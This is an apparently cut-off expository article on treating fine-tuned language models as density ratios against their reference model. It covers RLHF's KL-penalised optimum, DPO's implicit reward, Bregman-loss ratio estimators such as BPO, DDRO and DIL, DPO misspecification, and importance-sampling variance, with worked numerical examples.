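# Fine-tuned language models as density ratio estimators against their reference model

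## What does it mean to read a fine-tuned model as a density ratio?

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train one on a very large collection of documents, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, human judgements or automatically checked tasks, until it answers questions and follows instructions the way they want. The original model and the fine-tuned model each give a probability for any response to any prompt. Dividing the fine-tuned model's probability by the original model's shows how many times more likely fine-tuning made that response. Statisticians call such a quotient a density ratio, and they have a large body of theory on how to estimate these ratios from samples and how the estimates fail.

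Language model researchers use the logarithm of this ratio as a score for the quality of a response, as a quantity to penalize during training, and as a record of what fine-tuning changed. The ratio is easy to compute, but it is hard to say what it estimates, if anything.

### Policies, reference models and their ratio

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it; *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes this definition out in full. A model considered this way, as a probability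 distribution over complete responses y to a prompt x, is a policy, written π(y|x). The term comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The reference model, π_ref(y|x), is a fixed model for comparison, usually the saved copy from which fine-tuning started. The density ratio is

w(y|x) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

If w is 6, the policy produces the response six times as often as the reference does, and if w is 0.5, it does so half as often. The log-ratio, log w, is positive in the first case and negative in the second. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72.

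Both probabilities are products over the same tokens, so w is a product of per-token ratios and log w is a sum:

log w(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) ],

where s_t stands for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. Take a response of three tokens to which the policy gives probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3. The per-token ratios are 2, 1 and 3, so w is 6, and the log-ratios 0.69, 0 and 1.10 add up to 1.79. The decomposition involves no approximation. In code it amounts to adding up the log-probabilities under each model and subtracting, which is how Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, implements it.

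The ratio w exists only where the reference probability is not zero, so the policy's support (the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability) must lie inside the reference's. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose cases include a reference model and the policy trained from it, shows how the product form makes this condition easy to violate. If a single step is possible under the policy but impossible under the reference, the whole sequence has no ratio. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in theory w is finite on every response for ordinary language models. But a sampling procedure that discards all but the most likely tokens gives the rest zero probability, and the condition can then fail. Even a response with positive reference probability may never appear in a million samples.

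One more definition completes the set. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from policy to reference is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y~π} [ log w(y|x) ].

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because averaging over the reference's responses instead, with the ratio inverted, generally gives a different number.

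### From a reward to a ratio, and back

Nothing so far suggests that log w should measure quality. The suggestion comes from a standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, developers train a separate network to predict the comparisons by giving each response a score r(x,y), and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses while a penalty holds it near the reference. For each prompt, the policy is supposed to maximise

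E_{y~π} [ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The number β > 0 sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect.

With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form. Writing the KL divergence as an average merges the two terms into one:

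E_{y~π} [ r − β log(π/π_ref) ].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r, the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

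β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the assumptions behind this argument, which are that Z is finite and that the policy and reference have the same support. Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

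Read in the other direction, the same equation recovers the reward from the two models:

r(x,y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this inversion into a training method, usually called DPO. DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward network. It scores each response by β log w, the implicit reward. Showing that this training estimates a density ratio in the statistician's sense requires a separate proof, which Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) give in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*.

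The remaining term, β log Z(x), cannot be computed in practice because Z sums over every possible response. The term is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between them. It can differ between prompts, so an implicit reward of 1.8 on one question and 0.8 on another does not show that the first answer is better.

In an example with three possible responses, the reference model assigns them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r) gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which sum to Z = 1.219.

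| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | w | log w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.739 | 0.821 | −0.198 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.201 | 2.231 | 0.802 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.061 | 6.064 | 1.802 |

Each log-ratio equals the reward minus log Z, which is 0.198, so differences between log-ratios equal differences between rewards: 0.802 − (−0.198) = 1 and 1.802 − 0.802 = 1. The best response is still the least likely of the three at the optimum, because the reference gives it a low probability and, at this β, two extra units of reward raise its probability relative to response A by a factor of only about seven. The KL divergence of the optimum from the reference is 0.124 nats.

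Halving β to 0.5 moves the optimum to about 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The gaps between log-ratios become 2 nats and must be multiplied by β to return to 1. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β equal to 1 would give identical probabilities, so someone who has the two models but does not know β cannot tell the two cases apart. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, where they used the log-ratio between a model before and after reinforcement learning as a reward for a different model. The scale of that signal depends on the first model's rewards and its β, neither of which can be recovered from the pair of checkpoints, so they had to adjust the strength of the new model's own penalty during training.

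The ambiguity is larger for single tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token as a separate decision and find that, at the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in V. Here V is the total reward still obtainable from a given position, net of the penalty. Over a full response, the changes in V cancel except for the value at the start, which is again β log Z(x). They don't cancel at a single token, so a large log-ratio there may mean that the token itself was rewarded or that it made more reward obtainable later. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result behind this: behaviour alone determines a reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state, which here is the text so far.

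### The computed ratio and the target ratio

Running two language models over the same response gives the exact ratio of their probabilities, apart from rounding, with no sampling and therefore no standard error. Training estimates the target ratio, and that estimate can be wrong. The target is the ideal ratio that training tries to recover, such as π*/π_ref for the reward that people actually care about. The formula that returned the rewards in the table uses π*. With a real fine-tuned model, one substitutes π and hopes that it is close to π*.

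Suppose that training in the three-response case stops at probabilities 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, each within about six percentage points of its optimal value. The log-ratios are −0.118, 0.693 and 0.693. These are correct for the two models, but they estimate the target poorly where accuracy matters most, at response C, whose log-ratio should be 1.802. The implicit reward is the same for B and C, although C's actual reward is twice B's. Because C is rare, a small error in its probability produces a large error in its log-ratio.

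Checking whether the policy is consistent with its implicit reward can't detect the mistake, because every policy passes that check. For any policy π whose support lies within the reference's, we can define a reward r = β log(π/π_ref). Then exp(r/β) is w, the sum Z is Σ π_ref · w = Σ π = 1, and the optimal policy for this reward is π itself. The policy that stopped at 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 is optimal for the rewards −0.118, 0.693 and 0.693. A model fine-tuned on random strings would have an implicit reward too, and random strings would score highest under it.

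Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) rely on this generality in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They apply the reward formula to models such as Vicuna, whose developers fine-tuned it on shared ChatGPT conversations by ordinary supervised learning, without a reward. The algebra allows this. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues reach the same conclusion at the level of tokens, that a language model is always optimal for some reward, and add that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, has a simpler version of this result. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) observes that the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. An implicit reward is therefore not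 evidence that a model learned what its trainers wanted. That evidence has to come from something other than the formula, for instance from agreement with human judgements on responses that weren't used in training.

In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) formed log-ratios from 221 pairs of existing models in the Llama and Mistral families and used each as a reward on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which people have verified which response is better. A log-ratio can be computed for every pair of models, but when the two models scored about the same on a separate test of alignment with human preferences, it picked the better response about half the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the gap between their scores widened. This correlation is over pairs from two model families and does not establish what makes a ratio informative, but the results do show that not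 every ratio between two competent models is a useful reward.

A computed ratio can be wrong because the target distribution π* was badly chosen or because training did not reach it, a distinction drawn by Korbak and his co-authors. If the reward leaves out something people care about, π* is the wrong target, and better training only brings the model closer to the wrong distribution. If the reward is right, training may still fall short of π*, and Kim and colleagues name limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation as the usual causes. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* cautions that when a policy is trained on comparisons between responses, the implicit reward changes along with the policy throughout training, so the identity does not show that training maximised any fixed score.

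### Reward, penalty and record of change

The three uses of the log-ratio have different requirements. As a reward, β log w ranks responses, and the ranking is only as good as the match between the computed ratio and the target. This use is the most demanding because the ratio must be right for each response, including those that both models rarely produce.

Using the log-ratio as a penalty doesn't require a hidden target. The KL term in the objective depends on the current policy, and the objective can be rewritten to give each response a score of r − β log w, its reward minus a penalty for having become more likely than under the reference model. In the table, this score is 0.198 for all three responses: 0 + 0.198 for A, 1 − 0.802 for B and 2 − 1.802 for C. The scores are equal at the optimum, so shifting probability between responses can't improve the objective. Problems can still arise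 because developers must estimate the average log-ratio from a limited number of samples, and because a small average does not by itself guarantee the good behaviour they want.

By definition, log w is exactly the change in a response's log-probability between two checkpoints. Mitchell and colleagues call it a behaviour delta and treat it as transferable between models. They add the delta of a small fine-tuned model to the log-probabilities of a large model that has not been fine-tuned, and sample from the result. This closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large one, averaged over three model families with GPT-4 as the judge.

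In a sharper comparison, Feng and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that reinforcement learning had raised to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, and a 7-billion-parameter student that already scored 56.7%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered its score to roughly 50%, while training it on the teacher's log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. The log-ratio subtracts what the teacher already did before reinforcement learning, including its weaknesses, and keeps the change. This result is good evidence that the log-ratio holds something useful beyond the pair of models it came from. It is weaker evidence that the log-ratio equals the reward used in the original training, because that would also require the teacher to have reached the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, and the student's accuracy could rise even if the teacher had not.

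## When does preference training estimate a density ratio?

Statisticians usually estimate a density ratio r*(x) = p_nu(x)/p_de(x) from samples of the numerator distribution p_nu and the denominator distribution p_de, without a formula for either. Language model developers have a similar problem with preference data. They have responses that people preferred and responses that people rejected, but no formula for the probability of either kind. DPO is a standard ratio estimator applied to such data. Which ratio it estimates depends on how the pairs were collected and on which distributions the policy can represent.

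### Estimating a ratio from samples

In *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) advise against the obvious method of fitting a model to each distribution and dividing in high-dimensional problems, because dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify the error in the numerator. A small error in the denominator can also change the ratio a lot. If the true probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio is 2, and underestimating the denominator by 0.0005 doubles it to 4.

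A classifier avoids both fits. Pool the samples, label each one by the distribution it came from, and train a classifier to output the probability c(x) that x came from the numerator. Bayes' rule then gives

r(x) = (n_de / n_nu) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where n_de and n_nu are the two sample sizes. With equal samples, an output of 0.8 means a ratio of 4. With three times as many denominator samples, the same output means a ratio of 12.

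Logistic regression is the usual classifier for estimating a density ratio. Sugiyama and colleagues report that it has the smallest asymptotic variance in a broad class of estimators if its model is correct. They expect the model to be wrong in practice, and in that case they prefer to fit the ratio directly.

Their framework covers both approaches with one error measure. For a convex function h, the Bregman divergence between a true value a and an estimate b is

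B_h(a‖b) = h(a) − h(b) − h′(b)(a − b),

the gap at a between the curve h and the tangent to it at b. If h is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when a equals b. To fit a ratio, set a = r*(x) and b = r(x) and average over the denominator distribution. This seems to require r*, the unknown. But r* matters to the fit only through the average of h′(r)·r* over p_de, and multiplying p_de by r* gives p_nu, so this is just the average of h′(r) over p_nu. Apart from a constant, what remains is

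L(r) = E_de[ h′(r) r − h(r) ] − E_nu[ h′(r) ],

which samples from the two distributions are enough to estimate. Each choice of h gives a different method.

| Method | h(r) | Loss, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | r log r − (1+r) log(1+r) | E_de[log(1+r)] + E_nu[log(1+1/r)] |
| KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) | r log r − r | E_de[r] − E_nu[log r] |
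| LSIF (least-squares importance fitting) | (r−1)²/2 | ½ E_de[r²] − E_nu[r] |

The original form of KLIEP adds a normalisation constraint, which requires the fitted ratio to average to one over the denominator distribution, as a true ratio does. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) includes this constraint in its overview of these methods. With the logistic loss, but not the other two, estimating the ratio is equivalent to estimating its inverse. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) traces this symmetry to the identity h(r) = r·h(1/r).

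### Preference odds as a ratio

Kim and colleagues apply this machinery to preference pairs and call the result Bregman preference optimization, or BPO. Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l as σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where r is now the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The odds of that preference are exp(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, r equals β log w* + β log Z(x), and the Z terms cancel in the difference. So

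p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) / p(y_l ≻ y_w | x) = [ w*(y_w|x) / w*(y_l|x) ]^β.

The left side depends only on people's preferences and the right side only on the two models. Kim and colleagues take the reciprocal of each side and define a data ratio and a model ratio:

R_data = p(y_l ≻ y_w | x) / p(y_w ≻ y_l | x), R_θ = [ w(y_l|x) / w(y_w|x) ]^β.

Training should make R_θ match R_data on every pair. This determines the whole policy, because the ratios π(a|x)/π(b|x) for all pairs of responses and the requirement that probabilities sum to one together fix every probability.

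The exponent β strongly affects the size of w. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, R_data is 0.25. When β is 1, w must be four times as large for the preferred response as for the other. When β is 0.1, w must be 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as large for the same preference.

R_data is a density ratio in the ordinary sense. Its denominator is the distribution of pairs in the order in which people ranked them, and its numerator is the distribution of pairs in the reverse order. Nobody has to collect reversed pairs, because swapping the responses in a recorded pair produces one. Swapping also turns R_θ into 1/R_θ. The general loss therefore becomes an average over recorded pairs alone:

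L_h = E[ h′(R_θ) R_θ − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ) ].

With half the logistic h from the table, this is E[log(1 + R_θ)]. Writing R_θ out in terms of w gives

−E[ log σ( β log w(y_w|x) − β log w(y_l|x) ) ],

which is the DPO loss. DPO is thus a logistic classifier that judges whether a pair is in the order that people gave it, and the log-odds it outputs are differences in implicit reward.

KLIEP and LSIF give R + log R and R² − 2/R on each pair. For the pair with an 80% preference, all three losses have their expected minimum at R = 0.25, and Kim and colleagues prove in general that every strictly convex, smooth h leads to the same optimal policy if the model has enough capacity. The losses differ in how strongly each pair affects training. With the logistic loss, a pair's weight in the gradient is R/(1+R), which shrinks toward zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. KLIEP's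 weight is 1 + R, which never drops below one, and LSIF's is 2R² + 2/R, which grows when the margin is wide in either direction.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so R is 1 and the weights are 0.5, 2 and 4. LSIF's initial gradient is therefore eight times as large as DPO's. Kim and colleagues propose a rescaled loss, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). Its parameter λ controls how much weight goes to pairs with wide margins, and they set its scaling constant s to 4 to match DPO's initial gradient.

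They compared the losses on dialogue by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the responses, and they measured diversity by the average entropy of the model's predictions.

| Loss | Loss on one pair | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against the starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
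| Logistic (DPO) | log(1+R) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | R + log R | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| LSIF | R² − 2/R | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA | R^(λ+1)/(s(λ+1)) − R^(−λ)/(sλ) | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

The three classical losses are within two points of each other, which is too close to rank them. They also used the same learning rate despite their different gradient scales, so the table partly compares step sizes. The result for SBA is clearer, and it improves both quality and diversity. Earlier generalisations of DPO tended to improve one while reducing the other. The one with the highest win rate against preferred responses reached 54.5%, with an entropy of 2.53. On summarisation with the larger GPT-J, SBA won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries and DPO won 47.0%, and SBA again had higher entropy. In theory all these losses have the same optimum, so the gains must come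 from how the losses behave before training reaches it.

BPO's best-known result is weaker evidence for the density ratio reading because it comes from applying the Bregman loss on top of SimPO. SimPO scores responses without a reference model, so the quantity fitted was not w. In that run, a Llama-3 8B model reached a 55.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, compared with 53.7% for SimPO. In a Mistral-7B test that built on DPO instead, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 19.1%.

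The derivation extends easily to other rewards. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty C from the reward of every response labelled unsafe. This multiplies the model ratio by exp(−C(s_w − s_l)), where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The logistic case reproduces SafeDPO, an existing method whose safety margin was originally a heuristic. A very large C made training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues swap the two responses when only the preferred one is unsafe, drop pairs in which both are unsafe, and use a moderate C on the rest.

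### Ratios between distributions of responses

BPO compares the two orders of a pair. Two other methods estimate a ratio between distributions of single responses. This is closer to classical density ratio estimation and doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, but each method needs an assumption about where the responses came from.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, define p⁺ as the distribution of preferred responses and p⁻ as the distribution of non-preferred ones, and want the policy to equal p⁺. Their method, DDRO, assumes that the reference is a fixed mixture of the two,

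π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻,

with the same t for every prompt. This holds if the reference model wrote all the responses, people then labelled each one as good or bad, and the share of good ones was the same for every prompt. Dividing by p⁺ gives 1/w* = t + (1 − t) g*, where g* = p⁻/p⁺. A classifier that separates good responses from bad ones estimates g*, and the equation converts it to w*. In practice there is no separate classifier. DDRO expresses g through the policy, as g_θ = (1/w − t)/(1 − t), and trains the policy with the logistic loss.

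When t is one half, that loss is −log w on preferred responses and −log(2 − w) on non-preferred ones, apart from constants. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and the second lowers the policy's probability on the non-preferred ones.

Under the mixture assumption, Bayes' rule implies that the target w*(y|x) is the probability that people label y as good, divided by t. If half of all responses are good (t = 0.5), a response that everyone approves of has a target ratio of 2, and one that 10% of people approve of has a target ratio of 0.2. The ratio can't exceed 1/t, so its range is far smaller than that of BPO's target at β = 0.1.

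Higuchi and Suzuki prove that if the policy class contains p⁺, the fitted policy approaches p⁺ as data accumulate, whatever model describes people's preferences. The statistical part of their bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the smaller sample's size. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any response in its support. For whole paragraphs of text, m is tiny, so the theorem establishes convergence but gives little information about the error at realistic sample sizes.

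In experiments with Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, DDRO matched or beat KTO and BCO, two other methods that use unpaired labels, on four of five benchmarks. It also performed about as well as DPO, or slightly better, without using the information about which responses were paired. Training was unstable at first, and the version tested uses a modified loss. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from a pool of other language models, so the mixture assumption held at best approximately for the models being trained.

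Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, also want the policy to imitate chosen responses, but they estimate π_chosen/π_ref. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), starts by minimising KL(π‖π_chosen). Adding and subtracting log π_ref turns this into maximising

E_{y~π}[ log( π_chosen / π_ref ) ] − KL(π‖π_ref),

the familiar KL-penalised objective with a log density ratio as the reward and β equal to 1. Its optimum is w* = π_chosen/π_ref. Here Z is exactly 1, so no unknown constant is left over for each prompt. DIL fits w to this target with a Bregman loss, taking numerator samples from the chosen responses. With LSIF, the loss for one pair is ½ w(y_l)² − w(y_w).

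DIL uses the rejected responses as its denominator samples, which should come from the reference model. This is correct if the rejected responses are a fair sample of the reference's output, for example when people or a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and the reference generated the rejected ones. It is wrong if the reference generated both and people picked the better one, because the rejected responses are then only the half of its output that people didn't pick. Suppose a response makes up 0.3% of the chosen responses and 0.1% of the rejected ones. The reference generates it 0.2% of the time, so the correct ratio is 1.5, but the estimate will be 3. No policy can match all the chosen-to-rejected ratios when the two distributions differ, because the ratios, weighted by the reference's probabilities, then add up to more than one.

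Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that both responses could serve as denominator samples. They used only the rejected ones because they wanted to lower their probability and because this worked. But when they derive the standard reward-model loss from imitation learning in the same paper, they let an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses stand for the reference, which is DDRO's assumption with t equal to one half. The assumptions of DDRO and DIL cannot both hold for the same data unless the good and bad responses have identical distributions, so the choice between the methods should depend on where the responses came from.

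On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the score of a Llama-3 8B model from 46.3% to 38.7%, while DIL raised it to 49.0%. The choice among logistic, KLIEP-type and LSIF losses changed DIL's score by about two points. With the dialogue dataset and base model that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-4 preferred DIL's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 65.0% of the time, against 59.4% for DPO. Kim and colleagues measured 48.5% for DPO in nominally the same comparison. This eleven-point difference is larger than most differences between losses within either paper, so win rates from separate papers are weak evidence of which ratio estimator is best.

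Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO as a member of their family, and a short calculation shows when this works. Suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution p_c and rejected ones, independently, from p_r. Given two responses a and b, the log-odds that a is the chosen one are

log[ p_c(a)/p_r(a) ] − log[ p_c(b)/p_r(b) ].

This is a Bradley–Terry model with log(p_c/p_r) as the reward, so DPO's optimum satisfies β log w* = log(p_c/p_r) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore has the same target as DIL if the rejected responses come from the reference and β is 1, but not otherwise.

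### Models trained without preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example responses, and its loss doesn't include the reference model. The numerator of w is fitted to the examples, and the denominator to whatever text the reference learned from. Using w to estimate how those two bodies of text differ therefore means dividing two separately fitted densities, a method that Sugiyama and colleagues found to perform poorly.

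The ratio is easier to estimate when the denominator is the reference model itself, because its probabilities are known exactly. With r = w = π/π_ref in the KLIEP loss, the first term, the average of w over the reference, is 1 for every policy, and the second is the supervised loss up to a constant. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore KLIEP with a known denominator. Errors in the numerator remain, and they distort w most on responses that the reference rarely produces, like response C in the previous section.

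After reinforcement learning, the log-ratio equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt, only at the optimum, and only if the policy could have been any distribution at all. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what replaces the formula when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference:

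θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁺ A r.

Here θ₀ and θ* are the parameters of the reference and the optimum, A contains the gradients of the reference's probabilities for each response, and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the model's distribution is to its parameters. Two rewards with the same A r lead to the same policy, so even from a fully trained model we can recover only the part of its reward that a change in its parameters can express.

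### When the policy cannot represent the target

The same limitation has worse consequences for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO selects, from all the implicit rewards its policy class can produce, the one that best predicts the preference data, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it was compared. If the true reward is in that set, DPO selects it regardless of the weights, but otherwise the weights affect which reward it selects.

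Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Suppose that almost all the data compare the first response with the third. People usually prefer the first, whose reward is higher by 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. Those comparisons don't involve the second response, but its probability still falls because the policy can fit them only by raising θ. The results for β = 10 are as follows.

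| Response | True reward | Reference | After DPO | Best policy for the KL-penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Second | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

DPO has reversed the order of the two best responses and made the policy worse than the reference. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help. Poor coverage is not the cause, because the reference produces every response equally often. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward avoids the problem because its updates depend on how the reward varies across all the responses the policy produces.

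The failure occurs only when the data is severely imbalanced. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would move θ in the right direction. The example also has only one parameter, while a language model has billions. It proves that the failure is possible, but how often it matters in large models is an empirical question.

Gopalan and colleagues offer some evidence that DPO does worse when the policy cannot fully express the reward. Their variant, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response, which can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. It penalises offsets that would change the policy that reinforcement learning reaches. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. However,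 the offsets may also have helped by absorbing mislabelled pairs, which would have little to do with what the policy can express.

### Is DPO equivalent to reinforcement learning only under a condition?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise an objection that would apply even to a policy that can represent anything. They argue that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback have equivalent objectives only if the optimal policy π* gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*,

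log[ π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) ] = log[ π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ] + ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) / β.

If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, the first term can outweigh the second, and the optimum still favours it too.

This happens in the three-response example from the previous section. For C against A, the first term is −4.5 and the second is 2, so the optimal policy still produces A about twelve times as often as C. But β log w recovers the difference in their rewards. People who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer C to A 88% of the time, and DPO fits this preference by making the difference in log w equal to 2, which gives the same π*. The equations that connect the two methods hold for any reference that gives both responses nonzero probability.

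The condition that Yang and colleagues identify determines whether the shared optimum ranks responses as people do. DPO and reinforcement learning share that optimum even when the condition fails, and they note that reinforcement learning would then also arrive at a policy favouring the rejected response. Their practical warning is sound, because a falling DPO loss shows that the policy has moved towards preferred responses relative to the reference, but the policy may still write the rejected ones more often. Their remedy adds a constraint that favours policies ranking each pair correctly. Where the constraint has an effect, it changes the target, so log w no longer equals the original reward divided by β.

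They also argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because its gradient weakens as the policy improves. How much it weakens depends on β. For the policy to rank C equal to A, the gap in log-probability must grow by 4.5 nats. By then the pair's weight in the gradient, which starts at 0.5, has fallen to 0.01 if β is 1, but only to 0.39 if β is 0.1.

### Why a log-ratio and not some other score?

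The derivations so far obtain the log-ratio from a KL penalty or from a choice of target. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume neither and ask which data would make the log-ratio the right score. They rescale w to sum to one over all responses and treat the result as a distribution that describes the information needed to update the reference into the target policy.

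Suppose that the chosen responses come from the reference itself, which is roughly the case when developers have already fine-tuned it on them, and that the rejected ones come from some other policy π_l. Won and colleagues assume a power law:

π_ref/π_l ∝ ( π*/π_ref )^β.

In words, the step from π_l to the reference goes in the same direction as the step from the reference to the target. They prove that, under this condition, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant is the only form of reward for which preference training recovers π*. Part of the result follows from the calculation above for independently drawn responses. With p_c = π_ref and p_r = π_l, DPO's optimum satisfies β log w* = log(π_ref/π_l) plus a constant, and by the power law this is the desired w*.

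Solving the power law for π_l gives the ideal source of rejected responses, π_l ∝ π_ref (π_ref/π*)^β. In the three-response example with β = 1, this source would produce A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.963, 0.035 and 0.001. It differs from π* in the same direction as the reference does, but by more. A developer cannot sample from it without knowing π*, so the formula is more useful for judging a dataset than for building one.

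Won and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic distributions built to satisfy the power law. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four alternatives, including SimPO. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real data satisfy the power law. On real instruction-following data, they compared two accounts of what preferences reflect. In the first, preferences reflect the change from reference to target, and the right reward is β log(π/π_ref). In the second, they reflect the target policy directly, and the right reward is β log π. They report that the first account fits better.

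## How quickly does the error grow as the model moves away from its reference?

The computed ratio w is exact however far apart the policy and the reference are. Distance matters when a developer reweights samples from the reference to estimate an average for the policy, or when training has to learn a target ratio from samples. The error in these estimates grows with the gap between the two distributions, and for long responses it can grow exponentially.

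### The variance of the ratio

The average of w over the reference's responses is always one, so its variance is

Var_ref(w) = E_ref[w²] − 1 = χ²(π‖π_ref),

which is the definition of the chi-squared divergence. In the three-response example from the first section, w is 0.821, 2.231 and 6.064, and the reference average of w² is 1.42, so the variance is 0.42. Response C makes up 1% of the reference's output and contributes 61% of that variance.

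The variance of w limits the accuracy of importance sampling. Suppose people have rated n responses from the reference, and a developer wants the average rating the policy's responses would receive. The developer can multiply each rating by its response's w and average the products, which gives an estimate that is right on average but may be far off in any one sample. Sanz-Alonso (2016) points out in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that if every rating is 1, the right answer is 1 and the estimate has variance χ²/n.

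The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of samples. It is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared weights, after the n weights are scaled to sum to one. It lies between 1 and n, and for large n it is close to n/(1 + χ²). In the example, 100 responses from the reference are equivalent to about 70 from the policy itself.

### Growth with length

If the per-token ratios whose product is w are independent under the reference, the average of w² is the product of the averages of their squares. With the same chi-squared divergence χ²₁ at each of T tokens,

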